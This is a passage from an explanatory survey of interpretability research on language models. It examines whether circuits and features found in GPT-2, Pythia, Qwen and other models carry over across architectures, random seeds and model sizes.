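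GPT-2's circuit is not a general explanation of attention sinks in language models. Sinks are widespread, although a few architectures have little or none, and other networks have them without this circuit's components. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite studies that found strong sinks in models with no query bias, in transformers with no banks of neurons, and in transformers with no position codes. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, notes that modern models do not add position codes to the word vectors as GPT-2 does.

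It is less clear whether the algorithm carries over. Ran-Milo and colleagues inferred that the other networks' circuits differ from GPT-2's because those networks lack the components, but they did not trace the circuits. They point out that a model without a query bias might get the same effect from a constant entry in the residual stream, which its query weights could turn into a fixed vector. That network would use GPT-2's algorithm with different components. Another network might produce sinks in a way nobody has yet described.

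The phenomenon can thus carry over to another model without the algorithm, and the algorithm without the parts, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Which level matters depends on the researcher's goal. Someone predicting whether a new model will have sinks can rely on the general pattern. Someone who wants to remove them needs to know the parts, because deleting the query bias has no effect in a model without one. Ran-Milo and colleagues add that designing a new architecture without one of these components may not prevent sinks, since training can produce sinks using whatever components are available.

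### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more drastic way to find out what a component does is to train the network to manage without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this with LayerNorm in all four sizes of GPT-2. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The researchers replaced $\sigma$, which varies from one position to the next, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each change.

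The models predicted text nearly as well without LayerNorm. On a filtered test set, removing it added between 0.03 and 0.10 to the error, which was about 2.4 to 2.8 for the best comparison models.

However, two features of GPT-2 disappeared. One was the unusual first position. In the original models, the entries of the residual stream vary far more in size at the first position than at other positions, but in the altered models the first position no longer stands out. Removing LayerNorm may not have caused this. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues also penalised any position whose $\sigma$ was far from the typical value, which directly discourages an unusual first position. Their comparison models kept LayerNorm and were trained without the penalty, so we cannot tell from them which change was responsible.

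The other was the effect of GPT-2's "confidence neurons". Earlier research had proposed that these neurons act through LayerNorm to adjust how sure the model is of its predictions. A neuron can do this by making the residual stream larger, so that LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it. In the altered models, ablating the confidence neurons no longer affected prediction quality. Their effect depended on LayerNorm, which the model could largely do without, but someone who had studied only the original GPT-2 might have thought that language models need these neurons.

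The altered models may also be less well calibrated. The largest one performed normally on most texts but was so overconfident on a tiny fraction of one test set that its average error on the whole set rose from 2.4 to 130. The confidence neurons may have been limiting this overconfidence before the change, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

LayerNorm also makes a common tool, direct logit attribution, less accurate. The method estimates how much each head adds to a word's score by treating LayerNorm's scaling as fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, its estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect, while in the version without LayerNorm they were exact. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, though researchers had expected it to.

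The title of the 2025 paper refers to transformers in general. At the ICLR 2026 conference, Baroni, Khara and colleagues narrowed the claim to small transformers in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They left open whether removing LayerNorm works beyond the largest GPT-2 model and Pythia.

### A pattern that GPT-2 lacks

A standard network can also mislead by lacking something that most other networks have. Researchers often assume that each transformer layer builds on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues tested this in seven families of models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the vectors that different layers add. The similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

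In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and sometimes fell to −0.4. Each layer therefore partly undid what the previous one had done. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, random vectors would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1. In OLMo's checkpoints, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear at 21%.

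GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not have this pattern, so anyone who tested the assumption only on GPT-2 would have found no reason to doubt it. The difference also matters in practice, because a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in one layer's output may be partly gone after the next layer.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the exception, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both use dropout. This is plausible, but so was the idea that dropout caused backup heads. Training the same network with and without dropout would test the suggestion directly.

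### Random rewards and the Qwen maths models

Newer standard networks can mislead researchers in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen models became a common choice for research on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For maths problems, a program can check the answers and reward the correct ones.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that the gains from random rewards did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models.

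Random rewards should teach a model nothing about mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains why using GRPO, a standard training method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for four answers become 1, −1, 1 and −1, so training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. With proper rewards, the first and third would be the correct answers, but when a coin flip sets each reward, they are chosen by chance. Rewarding only wrong answers is a less strict control, because those rewards still depend on which answers are correct.

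Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved anyway. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems in earlier training, so almost any further training might help it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation and attributes it to particular layers. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model could also improve on questions it had never seen.

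*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) looks for the cause in the training method, GRPO, which usually limits, or clips, how much a single update can change the model. According to the paper, clipped updates with random rewards mainly alter how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, which can affect its scores without teaching it any mathematics. The researchers believe their training problems were uncontaminated, because none of the datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but outsiders cannot check this thoroughly without the training data.

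Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, the original result is a poor basis for a general claim that reinforcement learning works without correct rewards, because the improvement did not appear in other model families. This also means we cannot ask whether those families use the same algorithm to produce it.

The finding concerns Qwen2.5-Math and may not apply to Qwen3, the family that Nanda recommends to newcomers. But it affects how researchers should interpret results from any training method tested only on the older models. A coin-flip reward is an easy control to run. If it raises Qwen's scores nearly as much as the proposed method does, most of the gain probably comes from something already in the model or from the training procedure. A second run on Llama or OLMo would then show whether the method itself adds anything.

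## Comparisons between networks that differ only in their random start

Two networks that differ only in their random seed are as alike as separately trained networks can be, so a finding should transfer between them more easily than between any other pair. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to hold between model families. A finding that does transfer may still depend on the architecture or data that the networks share.

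### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons across five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one network, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

Each network has about 98,000 neurons, so even a neuron with no real counterpart will correlate with something. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also mixed the neurons in each layer at random and searched among the mixtures. The score for neuron $i$ is its excess correlation,

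$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \tilde{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}\right)$$

where $\rho^{m}_{i,j}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\tilde{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best mixtures average 0.2, it scores 0.6.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a threshold the paper admits has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, just over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small, the field's favourite language model. The paper suggests that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

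Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that responds to that letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond just after a comma, in medical text or at certain positions in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effects. Some raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. A few change how confident the model is in its prediction, an effect that depends on LayerNorm. Others nearly switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first position, from which a typical head copies very little. This suggests one use for attention sinks.

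Two networks can have many features in common even when few of their neurons match. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds only to French text, while another has a neuron that responds equally to French text and three unrelated things. If the four features are equally strong and independent, the two neurons correlate at about 0.5, and the French neuron fails the test once the baseline is subtracted, even though both networks represent French. The test finds a shared feature only when each network has a neuron that responds mostly to that feature, which superposition makes uncommon.

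Patterns across many neurons can also recur even when the individual neurons do not match. In all five replicas, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common after about the middle layer. At the very end of the network, neurons that lower these probabilities outnumber them.

### Networks that combine permutations

In toy networks, researchers can compare whole algorithms across seeds. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as modular addition. Their main example used the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the one that has the same effect as doing them one after the other.

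Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. A group usually has several such sets of matrices, called representations. The simplest useful one here assigns +1 to reorderings made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Multiplying these numbers shows whether the answer is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possibilities. To find the exact answer, the network needs larger matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed this algorithm:

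1. The network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for its two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined reordering.
3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})$. For the right answer this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure becomes the trigonometric algorithm.

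Chughtai and colleagues examined networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But across 50 seeds on the five-object task, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Most learned two, typically the +1 and −1 set and a set of 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found evidence against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits would appear every time.

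Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but explained the networks differently. They trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six. Apart from the +1 and −1 case, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. In their account, most neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that move an object from one particular place to another.

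One such neuron tests whether the combined reordering moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves that object to some place $i$, and the second moves whatever is in some place $j$ to place 1, so the object reaches place 1 only if $i = j$. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first reordering as $i$ goes from 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second as $j$ goes from 1 to 5. The two numbers add to zero only when $i = j$. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

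ReLU turns negative sums into zero, which makes them look like a match, and the networks compensate with extra neurons. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since only an exact match would then give zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change in the trained networks, every answer was still correct and the already tiny error became smaller, an improvement that the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

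Stander and colleagues also showed that much of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. For example, the networks' scores correlate with the traces in step 3, but the number of cosets shared by the correct answer and a candidate answer also correlates with those traces. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later proposed another circuit for these networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), so the coset account may not be final either.

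Training networks from more random seeds could not have settled this dispute. If researchers misinterpret one network, they will probably misinterpret those trained from other seeds in the same way, and the mistake will look like a universal finding. Stander and colleagues made progress with an experiment whose result only their explanation predicted.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it could not vary how much it attended to each position. Both learned to place the numbers around circles. The network with ordinary attention then added the angles, as in the trigonometric algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention used a method they call the Pizza.

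On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. The point halfway between 7 and 8 lies at 225°, measured clockwise from 12. 5 and 10 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is directly opposite, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by averaging the two input points and identifying which line the result is on. Unlike the Clock, this method doesn't require multiplying the inputs together, and Zhong and colleagues think that makes it easier for a network with ordinary attention.

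The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The answer to 1 + 7 is 8 and the answer to 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. The scores for a possible answer $c$ reflect this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

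The extra factor is close to 1 for neighbouring numbers and 0 for opposite ones. Networks compensate for the zeros by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite each other on one circle is not opposite on another.

To test the explanation, Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

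Varying the network's width and the strength of its attention also revealed sharp switches between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Starting weights can affect the outcome too. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used methods that did not involve circles. Anyone who found the circles and looked no further would have concluded that both of the original networks used the Clock.

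### Five ways for circuits to match

Zhong and colleagues' two networks do the same task and arrange the numbers in the same way, but differ in the steps between. Whether they have "the same" circuit depends on which of Trott's five standards a researcher applies. For induction heads, the standards lead to these claims:

| Standard | A claim that researchers could test across networks |
|---|---|
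| Function | Each network has a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it |
| Position | The head sits about halfway through the layers |
| Development | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | The head uses information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configuration | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

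Trott treats function as the minimum standard. Agreement on the other standards gives more reason to think that two circuits are alike, and disagreement can be informative if researchers can trace it to a difference between the networks.

He tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. Such heads are simple and useful for prediction, so they should appear in most networks. He ran ten short stories through his 36 Pythia networks and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token. He tracked each network's highest share through training.

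Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. The position of the heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter networks, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

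The correlations somewhat overstate how closely the networks agree, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Few of Trott's checkpoints come after step 1,000, so he could have missed later differences. The networks also share a batch size and a training schedule, which may help synchronise them. A model trained on another schedule might form these heads after a different number of tokens.

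Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. His results are therefore about when and where an attention pattern appears. Two heads with the same pattern could still pass on different information.

### Training runs that go wrong

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the extra Pythia networks that Trott used, and describe them in *PolyPythias*. Including the originals, there are fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so a difference between two runs could come from either or both.

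Networks of the same size generally reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, this means that two networks give the same answer about five times in eight, if they choose each option equally often. This is a reason to compare networks' answers, not only their scores, before comparing their circuits.

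Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training error spiked and their accuracy fell suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights at each checkpoint to fit a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through these states in order. The outliers left one state too early and later fell back to another. They began to diverge from the other runs long before their test scores dropped, but the method was not a useful early warning because it needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

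A researcher who had only seed 3 or seed 4 might conclude that networks of this size normally lose abilities late in training, and look for the circuit that causes the loss. A researcher with one outlier and one ordinary run would see that they disagreed but not know which was typical. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, so the risk of choosing a bad one is not negligible. None of the forty runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier of this kind.

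OpenAI released only one training run of GPT-2 small, so researchers cannot check directly whether that run was typical. They can use the replicas as a partial check. If the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects appeared in several of them, it would be less likely to be an accident of OpenAI's run.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their search on features instead of neurons, which would avoid the problem of superposition. Sparse autoencoders supply these features, but they also start from random weights. Before using them to compare two networks, researchers need to know how much the autoencoders themselves vary from one random start to another.

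In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for writing them back into the activations. For each set, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

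Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Many features that appeared in only one autoencoder scored well on an automated test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so they were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder was unrelated. On average, however, features shared by more autoencoders were easier to interpret.

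The 30% and 42% overlap figures for Llama and Pythia depend on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. Overlap fell as the number of features rose and increased with longer training. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on total activity overlapped more than those with TopK, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders, found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2.

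Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activations, and that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the network uses. A feature missing from one autoencoder may still be present in the network, perhaps spread across several of the autoencoder's features or merged into a broader one.

If two autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds share only 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between autoencoders trained on two different networks is little evidence that the networks differ. A shared seed can cause the opposite error, making networks look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma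 2. Researchers can guard against both errors by training at least two autoencoders with different seeds on each network and measuring how many features they share before comparing networks.

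## Comparisons across sizes within one family

Researchers can find out how much size matters by comparing networks from one family, which share an architecture and training data but differ in number of parameters. If a finding holds in one of these networks but not in another, the difference in size is the most likely explanation.

### What changes with size

Pythia suits this kind of comparison, but its models still differ in several ways at once. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, list the dimensions of seven of them:

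| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads in total | Dimensions per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 48 | 64 |
| 160 million | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| 410 million | 24 | 384 | 64 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 384 | 128 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |

Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than its 410-million-parameter model. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models have the same number of each, so they differ mainly in width, and the same is true of the two largest models in the table. A researcher who finds a difference between the 410-million and 1.4-billion models can therefore rule out depth as the cause. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Pythia has only one seed at each size above 410 million.

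The number of parts in a model can matter more than the number of parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found similar patterns in the circuits of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, which differ greatly in parameter count but have similar numbers of connections between parts (about 11,000 and 10,000). It also found that two measures of its circuits had a correlation of 0.96 when five models were pooled, but only 0.01 on average within each model. The pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between the models, and five models are too few to tell which difference is responsible.

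Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters, and most work on whole circuits uses much smaller models. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters.

### Four circuits in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether circuits found in a small, fully trained model also appear in larger models and at other points in training. They tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks:

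- indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John
- greater-than, the task with the years of a war
- gendered pronouns, such as continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"
- subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

The researchers traced circuits only in the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, because the two largest required too much compute. Each prompt had a counterpart, such as "The key on the cabinet", that called for a different answer. For every connection in the model, they estimated how much the result would change if that connection carried its value from the counterpart. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried counterpart values. They repeated this at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints.

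All the models except the smallest reached about the same performance on each task, and they generally learned it after a similar amount of text. Larger models did not always learn faster. On indirect object identification, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million one. The attention heads involved also appeared at similar times across models. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name mover heads between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

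Tigges and colleagues compared algorithms in detail only for indirect object identification. Pythia-160M's circuit follows much the same steps as GPT-2 small's, from induction heads to S-inhibition heads to name mover heads, but copy suppression heads also help by lowering the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of the expected type of head by the effect of all the heads that could influence that step. For example, if all the heads feeding the name movers changed the result by 2 units and the S-inhibition heads accounted for 1.4 of them, the ratio would be 70%.

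In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. The same types of head therefore account for much of the effect at every size tested. But when a step scores 55%, heads that the researchers did not classify account for the other 45%, and in a larger model those heads could implement a second method. One clear difference between sizes was that the larger models used duplicate token heads and Pythia-160M did not.

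The individual heads changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 11 replaced the main head for continuing sequences. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads made up for the losses. A list of the heads at one checkpoint would have been wrong for a later one, although the steps the heads carried out stayed the same. Larger models tended to keep the same heads for longer.

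Circuits also grew with model size. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of parts in its circuit was 0.90 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, and 0.60 for gendered pronouns. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. Tigges and colleagues think that more heads play the same role in larger models.

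*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) disputes that size is the main cause of differences in how many heads a circuit occupies. It found that circuits occupy one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, and tens to hundreds of heads in models with ordinary attention. But *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which use grouped-query attention, and found the same kinds of components in each, spread over more heads in the larger models. The circuit in the 4-billion-parameter model had 189 heads. The attention design may affect how concentrated a circuit is to begin with, but it does not seem to stop circuits from spreading as models grow.

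### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model may answer "down". Induction heads seemed a natural explanation because they continue patterns from earlier in the text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. A head that only copies can't produce a word that is missing from the prompt, so the proposal depended on the same heads also matching patterns that are similar but not identical. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

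"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers. Some had one to six layers, with or without neurons, and a larger series at Anthropic ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never made this jump.

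The researchers then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ maps to a number between 0 and 1. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token. One-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it sooner, as the hypothesis predicts.

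In the smallest models, Olsson and colleagues also ablated the heads. Almost all the in-context learning in the models without neurons came from induction heads. They had no ablations for the large models, and rated their overall evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
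| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the argument relied mainly on timing and on the similar curves at every size. It also drew on examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, including a head that copied random sequences, as an induction head should, but also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Olsson and colleagues warned against extrapolating casually over many orders of magnitude, and suggested that above some size, other kinds of head might together contribute more than induction heads.

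Yin and Steinhardt tested one such alternative, *function vector heads*. The combined output of these heads is a vector that represents the task shown in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. When researchers add this vector to a prompt with no examples of that task, the model can still perform it.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They scored induction heads by how much attention each gave to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence. Their 12 models were the seven Pythia models in the table above, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

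The researchers compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. However, in most models the heads in each group also scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure, so ablating the strongest induction heads would also remove some heads that carry function vectors. To separate the two effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

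In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had a similar effect.

On Olsson and colleagues' own measure, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Induction heads still help large models predict tokens late in a text, but they no longer look like the main reason such models can learn a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues had found nearly the same score for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, so their measure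 is unlikely to capture what makes larger models better at learning from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is somewhat biased towards function vector heads, because they selected these heads by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where the heads attend in random text. They tested on tasks they had not used for selection, but heads that help with some few-shot tasks are likely to help with others. This bias can't easily explain why the gap grows with model size. However, the function vector scores showed no clear trend with size. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have unusually wide heads, and very low in Llama 2.

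Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In Pythia, they appear at about step 1,000, while function vector heads appear at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many function vector heads begin as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this, because it should delay or prevent the formation of function vector heads.

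Later studies support the distinction but add complications. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm at later positions in the text. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models and found that some of them work against the correct answer. Ablating the whole group removes these heads along with the helpful ones, so it may understate how much the helpful ones contribute.

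### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They detect these heads from the weights. To test a head on "Monday", they pass the word's vector through the first layer's neurons and then through the weights that determine what the head writes, and convert the result into a score for each possible output. The head succeeds if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. To count as a successor head, it must succeed on more than half of the items in a test set of numbers, number words, days, months, letters and similar sequences.

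They found heads that pass this test in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, which they studied most closely, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best. This head uses features for the last digit of a number, so "2", "32" and "172" share a feature. They trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from the vectors for numerals, then applied it to other items such as months and number words. It was right for 94 of these 102 items. They saw the same kind of feature in Pythia-2.8B and in a GPT-2 medium model from another training run.

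Gould and colleagues could also edit these features. When they took the vector for "fifth", removed the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head's top answer became "eighth". This did not work for days or letters, so the account of how the head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" is less complete than the one for numbers. The head also completes acronyms, but in all 64 numbered lists the researchers tested, it contributed more than any other head to predicting the next item.

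Gould and colleagues' finding held up better than Olsson and colleagues' proposal, partly because it is a weaker claim. Gould and colleagues claimed only that a head with a certain function exists in many models, and induction heads also exist at every size above one layer. Olsson and colleagues' proposal weakened on how much of an ability induction heads account for. A mechanism can persist in a larger model but account for less of an ability, because the model has room for other mechanisms.

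GPT-2 large is an exception even to the narrower claim. It has no head that passes the test, although smaller and larger GPT-2 models do. The test examines one head at a time, so it may have missed several heads that do the job together. The result may also be peculiar to the model's single training run.

### Extrapolating beyond the tested sizes

If a mechanism appears in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, a researcher can reasonably expect to find it in the sizes between them. GPT-2 large shows that this kind of inference can fail. The risk is fairly small, but the inference is still worth checking because doing so takes little effort.

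Conclusions about models larger than any tested rest on extrapolating a trend. Tigges and colleagues studied circuits in models spanning a 40-fold range of sizes, and the largest Qwen3 model is about 84 times bigger than the largest of these. Even if Qwen3 belonged to the same family, the extrapolation would cover a wider range of sizes than the evidence does. Extrapolating how much a mechanism contributes is also riskier than extrapolating whether it exists, as the case of induction heads suggests.

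A trend can also fail to hold within a much narrower range of sizes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial sequences that they had to learn from the prompt. With all identified induction heads ablated, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the task is impossible without induction heads. The largest model may have another method, or it may have some weaker induction heads that the researchers missed.

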